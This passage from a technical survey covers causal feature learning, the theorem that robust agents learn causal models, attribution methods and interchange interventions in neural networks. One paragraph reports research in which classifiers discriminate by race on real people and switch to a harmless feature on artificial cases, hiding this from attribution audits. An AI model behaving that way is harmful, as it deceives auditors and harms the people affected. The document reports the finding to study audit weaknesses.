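The environment appears only in the first factor, which cancels when we compute the probability of Y given its causes and effects. If a disease becomes rarer because fewer people smoke, a model that uses both smoking and coughing stays correct, because smoking supplies the right base rate and the cough adds information about the individual patient. A model that uses only coughing becomes wrong because it still reflects the old base rate.

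The environment may also alter the effects themselves. Behnam and Wang (2025), in *Measure-Theoretic Anti-Causal Representation Learning*, give the example of chest X-rays, which depend on the hospital's protocols as well as the disease. Their method learns features that are independent of the environment given the label Y. They report 84.4% accuracy on the medical data set Camelyon17, compared with 65.5% for the best earlier method in their comparison. Features that meet the independence condition perfectly still need the correction for prevalence, because the condition fixes P(features | Y) and not P(Y | features).

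Predicting from effects may have an advantage when labels are scarce. Schölkopf and colleagues argue that if X causes Y, unlabelled examples of X carry no information about P(Y | X). If Y causes X, they can help, for instance because cases with the same label form a cluster. To check this, they re-analysed published comparisons between methods that also learn from unlabelled cases and methods that don't. In one set of regression tasks, unlabelled cases reduced the error on all seven data sets that they had classed as predicting from effects (p = 0.0156, the lowest value the test can give with seven data sets). On the nine they had classed as predicting from causes, there was usually little improvement (p = 0.65). This evidence is limited because the data sets were few and had to be sorted by judgement.

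### A perfect predictor without causal features

Suppose a nurse weighs patients who can't stand by wheeling them onto a scale. Let Y be the patient's weight and D the weight of the wheelchair. The scale shows X1 = Y + D. The nurse then weighs the empty wheelchair and gets a second reading, X2 = D. The patient's weight is exactly X1 − X2.

If the hospital hands out wheelchairs without regard to patients' weight, X2 has no correlation with Y, because the covariance of X2 and Y is that of D and Y, which is 0. Nor does either cause the other. Measure everything as a deviation from its average and give Y and D variance 1. The best linear predictors are then:

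| Features available | Best linear predictor of Y | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 |
| X2 | 0 | 1 |
| X1 | X1/2 | 0.5 |
| X1 and X2 | X1 − X2 | 0 |

Statisticians call X2 a suppressor because it removes irrelevant variation from another feature. It belongs in the Markov blanket for the same reason as the allergy. X1 is an effect of Y, and X2, the wheelchair's weight, is the other cause of X1. X2 matters as much as X1 in the formula but is uncorrelated with the target, so researchers use suppressors to test attribution methods.

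The nurse's formula uses none of the causes of body weight, but it is always exact, even if patients become heavier, the hospital buys heavier wheelchairs, or heavier patients start getting bigger wheelchairs. So a model can deserve trust without using the target's causes.

We trust the subtraction because we know how a scale works, which is causal knowledge. But this is knowledge of how the target produces the features, and it gives us reason to use a model whose features include none of the target's causes. Someone who knew nothing about scales could also come to trust the formula by checking it on a thousand patients whose weights they already knew.

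The formula depends on the accuracy of the second reading. If X2 contains an independent error of variance s², the lowest possible error for a linear predictor is s²/(1 + 2s²), or about 0.08 for s² = 0.1. If the second scale breaks and always shows zero, the weight the nurse calculates for each patient will include the wheelchair.

### Richens and Everitt's theorem

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, ask what a system must have learned if it does well under many different changes. Their theorem is more specific than the good regulator theorem of 1970, which they note only establishes that some optimal controller is a deterministic, and possibly trivial, function of the system's state. People often cite the 1970 theorem as proof of a stronger claim, that any good controller must contain a model of what it controls.

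An agent observes some of the variables in its environment and makes one decision, such as choosing a label. A utility function scores the decision. The agent's policy is its rule for turning observations into decisions, and its regret is the expected utility it loses compared with the best possible policy. The theorem assumes that the decision doesn't influence the parts of the environment that affect utility, which is normally true in classification and regression. It also assumes that the best policy depends on the environment.

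The agent receives an exact description of each shift, but no new data to retrain on. Richens and Everitt compare the agent to a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have received a certain treatment, and who must assess them without trial and error. They argue that describing the shift only makes the task easier, so an agent without the description would need at least the same knowledge.

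The shifts cover a very wide range of local interventions, which change a variable by a rule that depends only on that variable's own value. Such a rule can set smoking to "yes" for everyone, add 3 to a blood reading, or swap "yes" and "no". The agent must have low regret under every local intervention on any of the environment's variables, including those it can't observe. It must also have low regret under random mixtures of these interventions, and when some of its usual inputs are missing.

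If the agent has zero regret under all of these shifts, an observer who knows the utility function can work out the causal model from the agent's policies. That model includes the causal graph and the probabilities for all variables that influence utility, directly or indirectly. The theorem holds for "almost all" environments, excluding only those with exact coincidences, such as a variable that changes the spread of the utility but never its average.

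### Recovering the causal model from the agent's choices

In the proof, the observer finds each probability from the point at which the agent switches from one decision to another. In a simplified version of the lung cancer example, the agent observes nothing, answers either "cancer" or "no cancer", and scores 1 if right and 0 if wrong. The observer wants to know p, the probability that a person gets cancer if an intervention makes them smoke.

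The observer starts with the shift "everyone smokes". Suppose the agent answers "cancer", so p, the probability of cancer under this shift, is above ½. Under the shift "everyone smokes and nobody has cancer", it must answer "no cancer". The observer then describes mixtures in which the first shift applies with probability q and the second with probability 1 − q. The probability of cancer in such a mixture is qp, so an agent with zero regret switches answers where qp = ½. If it switches at q = 0.625, then p = 1/(2 × 0.625) = 0.8.

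The observer repeats this for "nobody smokes". If the agent now answers "no cancer", the observer mixes in the shift "nobody smokes and everyone has cancer". A switch at q = 0.556 would mean that the probability of cancer without smoking is 1 − 1/(2 × 0.556), or about 0.1. Since 0.8 and 0.1 differ, smoking causes cancer. Repeating the procedure with stained fingers would give two equal probabilities, because stained fingers are only a proxy. For longer causal chains, the proof starts from the variables that enter the utility function and works backwards through their causes.

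An observer learns less from an agent with some regret. If the agent can lose up to δ in expected score, it may switch at any q where |2qp − 1| is at most δ, so the observer's estimate of p can lie between p/(1 + δ) and p/(1 − δ). With p = 0.8 and δ = 0.1, the range is 0.73 to 0.89. If smoking raised the risk only from 0.75 to 0.8, the observer could miss the effect. Richens and Everitt prove that, in general, the bound on the error in the recovered probabilities grows in proportion to δ when δ is small, and that the recovered graph may omit weak causes. They also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find policies with low regret.

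### Extensions to actions, goals and average performance

The 2024 theorem does not cover agents whose decisions change their surroundings, such as a robot that moves through a factory and transforms its products. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) proves a version that does. *General agents contain world models* (2025) considers new goals instead of new environments. It shows that if an agent is competent at a wide enough range of goals, an observer can use its policy to recover a model of what its actions do.

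Both the 2024 theorem and the result about goals require good performance in the worst case. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, assumes only low regret on average, and allows agents that choose at random. The proof uses bets. Before trying an action n times in a given state, the agent must commit to one of two predictions: that a certain outcome will follow at most k times, or that it will follow more often. An agent that bets well across all values of k has implicitly estimated the probability of the outcome. For one choice of a free constant in the proof, the average error of the recovered probabilities is at most

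√(3/n) + 1.5 × average regret

plus a term that shrinks in proportion to 1/n. With n = 1,000 and an average regret of 0.02, the first two terms come to about 0.085.

At n = 1 the bound is useless, and Nayebi notes that an agent with purely short-sighted goals doesn't need an accurate model of the world. Even when n is large, the recovered probabilities describe what follows from an action, and generally don't show which of two simultaneous features of a state causes the other. The result is weaker if the agent sees only part of the state, because different hidden mechanisms can then produce the same observations. Nayebi proves only that the agent's memory must distinguish histories that require sufficiently different predictions in this case.

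### What the theorem leaves open about ordinary classifiers

Richens and Everitt's theorem covers classification tasks, but an ordinary classifier doesn't meet its conditions. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), which follows their definition, treats an agent as a map from interventions to policies. A trained classifier is a single policy that receives no description of a shift and applies the same rule everywhere. If a classifier in the simplified lung cancer example answered "cancer" under every shift, its answers would have no switching point, so we could learn nothing about smoking from them. Because the best policy depends on the environment, no single policy can have zero regret in every environment.

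More elaborate systems also lack the required robustness. *stable-worldmodel* (2026) tested world models, networks that predict how an environment will develop, by using them to plan actions. Most of them planned successfully much less often after even mild changes to the environment.

A classifier may still predict well under the few distribution shifts it encounters in practice. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent robust to fewer shifts has learned some causal knowledge, though less than the full causal model, but they don't prove how much. The shifts they consider also exclude selection bias, which is how the make of the scanner became a predictor of cancer.

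The theorem limits what training can guarantee. Suppose a disease causes a symptom and a learning algorithm has unlimited data on both from one population. Without further assumptions, no algorithm can determine from these data which of the two causes the other. But anyone with a good policy for every shift in either variable could work this out from the policies, so no algorithm can guarantee such policies from these data alone. It needs extra assumptions or additional data, and Richens and Everitt note that even unlabelled cases from the shifted populations can in principle be enough.

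For agents that meet the conditions, the theorem concerns the information in their policies, not the features the policies rely on. It doesn't show that the causal model is stored in any particular internal component, and it doesn't imply that the agent ignores effects. In the earlier system where X causes Y and Y causes the symptom Z with strength c, an agent that knows c does best by predicting (X + cZ)/(1 + c²). Its error is 1/(1 + c²), which is lower than the cause-only predictor's error of 1 unless c is 0. Causal knowledge lets this agent weight the symptom correctly after each shift. A model that always ignored the symptom would have avoidable regret whenever the symptom was informative.

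## Simulations that test whether attribution methods find what a model uses

Judging whether a model's features match known causes requires knowing which features the model uses. For complex models, analysts usually rely on attributions, which score how much each feature contributed to an output. Simulations can test these scores because the experimenter knows the right answer, having built the data and sometimes the model too. Some common scores give credit to a known cause that the model does not use. Several recent methods designed to be causal can do this even more, because they describe the system that generated the data more than they describe the model.

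### The Shapley value

Many attribution methods build on the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. In attribution, the players are features and the winnings are the model's output for one case. Let N be the set of all d features, S a subset of them, and v(S) the model's expected output when we know only the features in S. The score of feature i is

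φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over all subsets S that don't contain i. The last bracket is the change in the expected output when we add feature i to S. The weight is the probability that exactly the features in S come before i in a random order. The Shapley value is therefore the average change a feature makes when we reveal the features one at a time in random order.

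Sarpong and Commey (2026) explain in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that this formula is so popular because it is the only rule that meets four conditions: the scores add up to the total, interchangeable features get equal scores, a feature that never changes v gets zero, and the scores for a weighted sum of two games are the same weighted sum of their scores. For a prediction, the total is the difference between the model's output for this case and its average output. Exact calculation is generally infeasible for more than about 20 features, so most of the popular SHAP methods approximate the scores. TreeSHAP is an exception because it calculates them exactly and quickly for models made of decision trees.

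### Two ways to remove a feature

The formula requires the model's output when some features are unknown, but a trained model needs a value for every feature. The interventional version fills each gap with values from the missing features' own distribution, ignoring the features we know. The conditional version uses the distribution of the missing features given the known ones:

interventional: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

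conditional: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

Sarpong and Commey note that the two agree only when the features are independent.

Suppose x1 measures how stained a person's fingers are and x2 measures how much they smoke. Both have a standard normal distribution, and their correlation is 0.8. The model uses only the stains, so f = x1, and we want to explain its output for a person with x1 = x2 = 1.

| | Interventional | Conditional |
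|---|---|---|
| v(no features) | 0 | 0 |
| v(stains) | 1 | 1 |
| v(smoking) | 0 | 0.8 |
| v(both) | 1 | 1 |
| **Score for stains** | ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 0) = 1 | ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 0.8) = 0.6 |
| **Score for smoking** | ½(0 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = 0 | ½(0.8 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.4 |

The versions differ because knowing that someone smokes a lot leads us to expect stained fingers, and so a higher output. The conditional scores make the model appear to rely partly on a known cause of cancer, although deleting the smoking column wouldn't change any prediction. The rule that a feature gets zero if it never changes v doesn't prevent this, because smoking changes v without changing f.

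The same error can lead an auditor to reject a good model. If the model used only smoking, the conditional scores would be 0.6 for smoking and 0.4 for stained fingers, and the auditor might conclude that it uses stained fingers as a proxy.

### Which version is right

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2020), in *Feature Relevance Quantification in Explainable AI*, defend the interventional version. They distinguish a feature of the world from the number that represents it in the model's input. Changing the entry for stained fingers in a patient's record changes neither the fingers nor the smoking. To find out what the model responds to, they therefore propose setting some entries and letting the others vary as they usually do, even if they are correlated with the ones that were set. Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026), in *FADO*, add that such scores match the effects of real interventions only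 when no feature influences any other. In general, the scores show how the model's output changes when someone edits the record, which can't establish what would happen if someone treated the patient.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice between interventional and conditional scores depends on the purpose. A rejected loan applicant wants to know which entries the bank's model based its decision on, so interventional scores are appropriate. A biologist who trains a model on gene activity wants to learn about biology. If the activity of several genes rises and falls together, the model may rely on a more or less arbitrary one of them, and conditional scores spread the credit over the group. But they spread it by correlation alone, so smoking would get 0.4 in the example whether it stained the fingers, the stains led people to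 smoke, or a third variable caused both.

The philosopher David Watson (2022), in *Conceptual Challenges for Interpretable Machine Learning*, objects that most such methods leave their target ambiguous. They may be explaining the model or the system that produced the data. For the model that reads only stained fingers, at least three questions have different answers:

| Question | Stained fingers | Smoking |
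|---|---|---|
| Does the output change if someone edits this entry in the record? | yes | no |
| Does the output change if someone changes this feature in the patient and then takes a new record? | yes | yes, because smoking stains the fingers |
| Does the risk of cancer change if someone changes this feature in the patient? | no | yes |

Causal agreement compares the features a model uses with the known causes of the outcome. An attribution method that mixes the two can't serve as evidence of agreement, because it has already added some of the known causes to its description of the model.

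The first question also matters most when conditions change. If stains and smoking always had the same value, a model that used stains and one that used smoking would make identical predictions. Conditional scores would be ½ and ½ for both models, while interventional scores would still differ between them. The models' predictions would differ only once stains and smoking stopped matching. For example, if smokers started wearing gloves that prevented stains, the model that used stains would fail.

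However, interventional scores can rely on cases that never occur. Combining one person's smoking with another person's fingers can produce a heavy smoker with unstained fingers, even if every real heavy smoker has stains. The model's behaviour on such a case may reveal little about its behaviour on real patients. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) built classifiers to exploit this weakness. The classifiers discriminated by a sensitive attribute such as race on real people, but switched to a harmless feature when they detected an artificial case. The attribution methods mostly tested the classifiers on artificial cases, so their scores hid the discrimination.

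### What the scores for one case leave open

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that even correctly computed scores may reveal very little about a model. Their theorems cover every method that meets two conditions. The scores must add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline output, and the scores for a sum of models must equal the sum of the scores for each model. Shapley values and integrated gradients both meet these conditions. Integrated gradients moves in a straight line from a baseline case to the actual one and adds up the model's sensitivity to each feature along the way.

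For moderately rich classes of models, including neural networks, using such scores can be no better than random guessing for some basic tasks, such as determining whether a small increase in a feature would raise or lower the output, or whether a model depends on a spurious feature.

For example, suppose two models predict risk only from the number of cigarettes a person smokes each day. Both predict an average risk of 10% across the population and 30% for a particular patient. The scores must add up to the difference between these risks, so the feature gets 20 percentage points in both models. But near this patient's value, predicted risk may rise with each extra cigarette in the first model and fall in the second, where it has passed a peak. Attribution for this patient therefore can't show whether a known cause has the right direction of influence in the model, which is one of the three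 tests of causal agreement.

In this example, scores for many patients would reveal the difference. The theorems also show what can happen within a class of models, but not how often it happens with models that people train. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then querying the model repeatedly. We can find out whether a higher cigarette count raises the output by entering a higher count.

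The baseline can also determine which feature gets the credit. Sarpong and Commey consider a model that multiplies two features, f = x1 × x2, and a case where both equal 1. Starting from (0, 0), integrated gradients gives each feature ½. Starting from (1, 0), it gives the first feature 0 and the second 1. By symmetry, starting from (0, 1) gives the first feature 1 and the second 0. If x1 is smoking and x2 is the use of a make A scanner, an analyst can credit only smoking by comparing the patient with a non-smoker scanned on the same make. That result would be correct for the comparison, but it wouldn't show that the model's output also depends on the scanner.

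These choices help explain why methods often disagree in practice. Sarpong and Commey cite work by Krishna and colleagues on six methods and four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 in that work.

### Suppressors

A good model may use a feature that has no association with the target, as the nurse's formula does when it subtracts the weight of the wheelchair. In *Scrutinizing XAI Using Linear Ground-Truth Data with Suppressor Variables* (2022), Rick Wilming, Stefan Haufe and colleagues used such features, called suppressors, to test attribution methods. They propose that a feature should count as important only if it has a statistical association with the target. They made artificial images by combining a pattern that depends on the class with a distractor pattern that doesn't. The patterns overlap in some pixels. A good linear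 classifier also uses pixels that contain only the distractor, because they let it subtract the distractor from the overlap. Most of the methods tested, including SHAP, couldn't distinguish these suppressor pixels from the ones that carried the class pattern.

Two further studies by the group found similar problems. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derived the scores mathematically for a problem with two features. Most of the methods studied gave the suppressor a nonzero score. *XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2024) used non-linear tasks in which networks classified images of Tetris-like shapes. Popular methods often located the shapes no better than random scores or simple edge detection did.

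Some of these failures are not evidence against attribution as a way of finding what a model uses. Suppose a patient is 20 kg heavier than average and sits in a wheelchair 5 kg heavier than average, so the scale reads 25 kg above average. Interventional Shapley values are +25 for the scale and −5 for the wheelchair, which matches the model's formula of scale reading minus wheelchair weight. Haufe's group would count the −5 as a false positive, even though the model uses the wheelchair's weight.

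The conditional version is harder to defend here. If both weights are normally distributed with the same variance, its scores are +16.25 for the scale and +3.75 for the wheelchair. The wheelchair's score is positive even though a heavier wheelchair lowers the nurse's estimate, so someone checking the direction of influence would think the formula adds the wheelchair's weight.

The benchmarks therefore show that people risk misreading attributions, because a high score doesn't imply that a feature predicts the target, let alone causes it. An auditor who rejected every model with a high score for a feature unrelated to the target would reject the nurse's formula. The results on non-linear images are more worrying, because scores no better than edge detection probably contain little information about any particular model.

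### Planted shortcuts

In *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether several kinds of explanation, including feature attribution, would reveal a model's reliance on an artificial signal to someone who didn't know which signal to look for. They added a signal, such as a visible tag, a stripe or a blurred background, to training images of one class. The images included hand X-rays, from which the model had to estimate the patient's stage of development. They verified that the models relied on the signal, and also trained normal models for comparison.

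The explanations were ineffective under these conditions, especially for signals that are hard to see, such as the blur. A blur isn't confined to one part of an image, so a map of important pixels has no distinctive region to highlight. The attribution methods also sometimes indicated that a model relied on a signal it didn't use. Their maps were therefore poor evidence of whether a model used a shortcut.

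A shortcut is easier to find when it has its own column in a table. Flaxman and colleagues took data on 42,613 customers from a real marketing experiment, in which a company had randomly chosen which customers to e-mail and recorded who then visited its website. They added a noisy copy of the outcome, a proxy for receiving the e-mail, and three columns of pure noise. A model trained on the table separated visitors from non-visitors almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.998 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). SHAP gave the copy of the outcome a score of 3.67 and no other feature more than 0.13, so anyone who knew what that column contained would have rejected the model.

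The smaller scores were much less informative. The e-mail, which had a real effect on visits, scored 0.09, the same as one of the noise columns. Attribution can reveal a dominant shortcut in tabular data but fail to distinguish a weak cause from noise.

### Methods that aim at causal effects

Three recent methods try to make attributions reflect causes. They differ in how they obtain the causal structure.

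*Causal SHAP* (Ng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) infers the causal graph from the data. It uses the PC algorithm, which first connects every pair of variables, then removes a connection whenever a statistical test finds the pair independent given some other variables. This assumes that no hidden variables influence the data. A second algorithm estimates the strength of each causal effect. The method then computes a Shapley value for each feature, with missing features responding to the known ones according to the graph. It multiplies each score by the feature's share of the total causal effect on the target and rescales the scores to add up to the right total.

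The method in *Causal Integrated Gradients* (Michiels, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) requires the user to supply an acyclic graph of the features. It trains an auxiliary model to predict each feature from its causes. Along the path from the baseline to the actual case, it assigns the predictable part of each feature's change to those causes and the rest to the feature itself.

Flaxman and colleagues' method, FADO, needs no graph. They trained a network on artificial tables from 11 families of causal systems, where they could calculate the true effect of every feature. Given a new table, the network estimates how much the target would change if someone raised each feature from one standard deviation below its mean to one above. Instead of a graph, the method relies on the assumption that the real system resembles the ones in training. FADO doesn't take a predictive model as input, so its estimates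 would be the same for any two models trained on the same table.

We can apply the formulas to the example of stained fingers, in which smoking causes the stains, using a baseline of 0 and the correct causal graph. The table also includes causal Shapley values, an earlier method that fills in the missing features by simulating interventions on the known ones.

| Method | Model reads only stains: score for stains / smoking | Model reads only smoking: score for stains / smoking |
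|---|---|---|
| Interventional Shapley values | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 |
| Conditional Shapley values | 0.6 / 0.4 | 0.4 / 0.6 |
| Causal Shapley values | 0.6 / 0.4 | 0 / 1 |
| Causal integrated gradients | 0.2 / 0.8 | 0 / 1 |
| Causal SHAP | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 |

All three causal methods describe the sound model correctly. But in a model that does not use smoking, causal integrated gradients gives smoking 80% of the credit, and Causal SHAP gives it all of the credit. Ng and colleagues prove that their method always gives zero credit to a feature with no causal path to the target, and they present this as a desirable property. The feature gets zero even if the model relies on it.

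The same happens with the lung cancer model that gives 2 points for smoking and 5 for a scanner of make A. Suppose half the patients smoke and half were scanned on make A, independently. For a smoker scanned on make A, the interventional scores are 1 for smoking and 2.5 for the scanner, while Causal SHAP with the correct graph gives 3.5 and 0. If the PC algorithm inferred the graph from the hospital group's biased sample, it would keep a connection between scanner and cancer, because no other variable explains their correlation. It might then treat the scanner as a cause.

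Causal integrated gradients would still credit the scanner, because nothing in the graph causes the scanner's make. Michiels and colleagues acknowledge that their method can credit features the model never uses. They describe it as "true to the data rather than to the model" and don't intend it for debugging models.

The methods should therefore do well in tests of whether they recover causal effects, and they mostly do. Ng and colleagues simulated data in which smoking and stress raise the risk of lung cancer and also lead people to drink coffee, which has no effect on the risk. Their reference scores came from applying SHAP without the coffee column:

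| Feature | Reference | Causal SHAP | Kernel SHAP, a standard method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking | 5.22 | 5.35 | 3.24 |
| Stress | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| Coffee | none | 0 | 1.95 |

Ng and colleagues count Kernel SHAP's score for coffee as a mistake. But coffee intake correlates strongly with the risk, so the model may well have used it. If it did, the score would be a correct warning that the model relies on coffee.

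In a second simulation, diet and sleep influenced heart risk only through body mass index. Causal SHAP gave sleep a score of 2.24 and Kernel SHAP gave it 0.32, while the reference value was 3.64. Ng and colleagues also used two real medical data sets whose true effects are unknown. They added features to the model in order of importance and measured how quickly its predictions improved. Causal SHAP had the best AUC on both data sets, but its lead was smaller than one standard deviation, and a method can do well on this test by ranking predictive features highly, whether or not they are causes.

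Michiels and colleagues simulated systems with 100 to 1,000 features and calculated how intervening on each feature in the world would change the model's output. Among features with no causes of their own, causal integrated gradients ranked the effects almost perfectly, while ordinary integrated gradients did much worse. The causal method was given the true graph and, in the main test, the true equations, although a version that had to learn the equations did almost as well. Removing or reversing arrows in the graph made the method perform worse, while adding arrows did little harm. An unmeasured confounder biased the scores.

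Which method looks best also depends on the question. Michiels and colleagues trained a network to recognise immune cells exposed to interferon, a signalling protein. Of the top ten genes from two standard methods, 94% to 100% had changed in activity. For causal integrated gradients, the figure was 34% to 52%, depending on the cell type. But that method gave higher ranks to the regulators that drive the response, whose own activity often changes little.

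Flaxman and colleagues tested FADO on eight types of simulated system, with 500 examples of each. Its estimates correlated with the true effects on the target at 0.79 to 0.98, compared with 0.34 to 0.64 for SHAP. Plain correlation with the target did at least as well as SHAP in all eight. FADO did better partly because the test systems came from the same families as its training data. It did worst in linear systems with Gaussian noise, where even unlimited observations don't generally reveal the direction of causation. An older method, LiNGAM, was slightly more accurate than FADO where LiNGAM's assumptions held.

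Flaxman and colleagues also tested simple structures separately. Averages over 50 versions of each were:

| Feature | True effect on the target | SHAP | FADO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct cause | 1.33 | 0.52 | 0.66 |
| Indirect cause, acting through another feature | 1.08 | 0.08 | 0.56 |
| Effect of the target | 0 | 0.52 | 0.00 |
| Effect of both the target and another feature | 0 | 0.53 | 0.00 |
| Proxy, with the common cause also in the table | 0 | 0.07 | 0.01 |

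SHAP gave the same score to a direct cause of the target and an effect of the target. This is appropriate if the question is what the model uses, since both are good predictors. The low score for the indirect cause is also appropriate, because the model could rely on the direct cause instead. However, an auditor can't tell from a high SHAP score whether a feature is a cause or an effect of the target without knowledge of the causal graph.

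FADO was less successful outside pure simulation. In the marketing data, it estimated an effect of 1.03 for the leaked outcome, although changing that column could not make anyone visit the website. It estimated the effect of the e-mail as −0.01, while the randomised experiment gave +0.22. When Flaxman and colleagues combined real features with simulated outcomes, FADO still assigned average effects of 0.35 to 1.12 to leaked outcomes and 0.18 to 0.53 to proxies. It also understated its uncertainty. In linear systems where the data don't determine the direction of causation, its 95% intervals contained the true effect for only 25% of true causes.

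Methods can disagree even with perfect causal knowledge, because they measure different effects. Two tests gave causal Shapley values the true causal model. In Michiels and colleagues' test, which measured effects on a model's output for individual cases, causal Shapley values came close to causal integrated gradients. In Flaxman and colleagues' test, which measured average effects on the target, their correlations with the true effects were only 0.52 to 0.77.

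### How often a favourable attribution could be wrong

Call an attribution favourable if it credits known causes and little else. Let π be the share of models that actually rely on a proxy or a shortcut. Let m be the probability that such a model gets a favourable report anyway, and h the probability that a sound model gets one. Then

share of favourable reports that are wrong = πm / [πm + (1 − π)h]

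If 30% of models rely on a proxy, and a method misses 20% of these while passing 90% of sound models, about 9% of its favourable reports are wrong. If the method passes models that rely on a proxy as often as it passes sound ones (m = h), the share is 30%, the same as without the attributions. This happens in Bilodeau and colleagues' worst case, where attributions do no better than guessing. It also happens when we use Causal SHAP, given the correct graph, to check whether a model relies on features with no causal path to the target, because every model passes.

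None of these experiments measures m on a representative collection of models, so they can't establish a general error rate. They give better evidence about the direction of the errors. Methods that use correlations or a causal graph to assign credit can move credit from a proxy to the cause behind it, which makes an unsound model look better. The size of this error depends on how closely the proxy follows the cause. In the example with stained fingers, conditional scores give the unread cause half the correlation, and causal integrated gradients gives it the whole correlation. Such errors are most likely when a good proxy exists, which is also when a model is most likely to have learned to use one.

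Interventional scores don't move credit in this way. They can still miss a shortcut if the model behaves differently on unrealistic cases, or if the analyst chooses a convenient baseline. In an audit, the more common problem may be false alarms, because the scores correctly show suppressors and effect features that an auditor might mistake for faults.

Interventional scores are therefore a better starting point for an audit of causal agreement than conditional or causal scores. When the question is specific, changing an entry directly is better still. A blur or a scanner's grain has no entry to change, so the analyst has to edit the image or look for the feature inside the network.

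## Experiments on the internal features of neural networks

An analyst who suspects that a diagnostic network relies on the grain a scanner leaves in its images may have to search the network's activations, the numbers its layers compute. Experiments on activations can show that an internal feature causes the network's output, but not that what the feature represents causes the disease. If changing the activations that encode the scanner's make changes the diagnosis, the network's output depends on the make, even though the make doesn't cause cancer.

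The two kinds of cause can even run in opposite directions. Lung cancer causes weight loss, but in a network that diagnoses cancer from weight loss, the feature for weight loss causes the output. A network can therefore diagnose correctly without matching every arrow in an epidemiologist's causal graph. Researchers usually compare networks with a different sort of causal model, a hypothesis about the steps by which a network computes its answer.

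### Probes and interventions

A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict some property of the input from a network's activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the later layers may not use it. Suppose one neuron in the lung cancer network is 1 for smokers, another is 1 for scans from make A, and the network diagnoses cancer exactly when the second neuron is 1. A probe would predict smoking from the first neuron with perfect accuracy, but changing that neuron would never change a diagnosis.

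Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, make the same point with a constructed network and conclude that probes can't measure what causes a network's output. Experimenters can measure this by intervening on activations, which means overwriting some of them, running the remaining layers and looking at the output. The simplest intervention sets a neuron to zero, but the neuron may never be zero on real inputs. An interchange intervention avoids arbitrary values by copying in activations that the same network produced on a different input.

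### An interchange intervention on an addition task

Geiger and colleagues explain the method with a network that adds three digits, x, y and z. The hypothesis is that it first computes S = x + y at some location L, and then adds z. The test has four steps:

1. Run the network on a first input, (1, 2, 3). It should output 6.
2. Run it on a second input, such as (4, 7, 9), and record the activations at L.
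3. Run it on the first input again, but overwrite the activations at L with the recorded ones.
4. Compare the output with the causal model's prediction. In the causal model, S becomes 4 + 7 = 11 and z is still 3, so the output should be 14.

The choice of inputs matters. The original example uses (4, 5, 6) as the second input and predicts 12, but the output would also be 12 if L held x + z or y + z. With (4, 7, 9), every hypothesis predicts a different output:

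| What L holds | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| nothing that the network uses | 6 |
| x | 9 |
| y | 11 |
| z | 12 |
| x + y | 14 |
| x + z | 15 |
| y + z | 17 |
| x + y + z | 20 |

Researchers repeat the swap for many pairs of inputs and report the interchange accuracy, which *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) defines as the proportion of swaps that have the same effect in the network and in the causal model. If the two agree for every pair of inputs and every intermediate variable, the causal model is a causal abstraction of the network. It leaves out most of the network's detail but correctly predicts what the network does under these interventions. For the variable S, the condition is

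C(a, with S taken from a′) = N(a, with L taken from a′) for all inputs a and a′

where C is the output of the causal model and N is the output of the network.

Two networks can give the same answers on every input even if only one has the hypothesised causal structure. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a small logic network that is correct on all four of its possible inputs. With two intermediate variables and 16 ordered pairs of inputs, there are 32 possible swaps. The network disagrees with the causal model on 6 of them, so its interchange accuracy is 81.25%. Further training on swaps raised its interchange accuracy to 100% without changing its answers on the four inputs.

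A high score is also stronger evidence for some hypotheses than for others. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) tested rival hypotheses about how GPT-2 small, an early language model, adds three numbers. The hypothesis that a layer holds the sum of all three had perfect interchange accuracy in every layer. But this test is easy to pass, because copying a layer's entire state from one run into another always copies the first run's answer too.

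A bad algorithm can also get a perfect score. For example, if a network diagnoses cancer from the make of the scanner, the causal model "make of scanner → diagnosis" can be a perfect abstraction of it.

### A task whose labels come from a known causal model

Geiger and colleagues also applied the method to a task in which both kinds of cause are known. A network takes two sentences and predicts whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread". An algorithm produced the labels by computing the relations between matching phrases, such as the two object phrases, and combining them step by step. The relation between the object phrases is therefore a cause of the target, and the experiment could test whether it is also a cause of the network's output.

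BERT, a language model that the experimenters trained further on this task, labelled 88.5% of the hardest test cases correctly, compared with 46.3% for an LSTM, an older type of network. The experimenters took 1,000 examples that the network had labelled correctly and swapped activations between all million ordered pairs. They then looked for the largest group of examples within which every swap matched the labelling algorithm. BERT had a sizeable group for almost every step of the algorithm, while the LSTM's groups were much smaller.

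Probes were less specific. They detected the relation between the object phrases in nearly all the locations the experimenters examined, but swaps showed that only a few of these locations influenced the answer in the right way.

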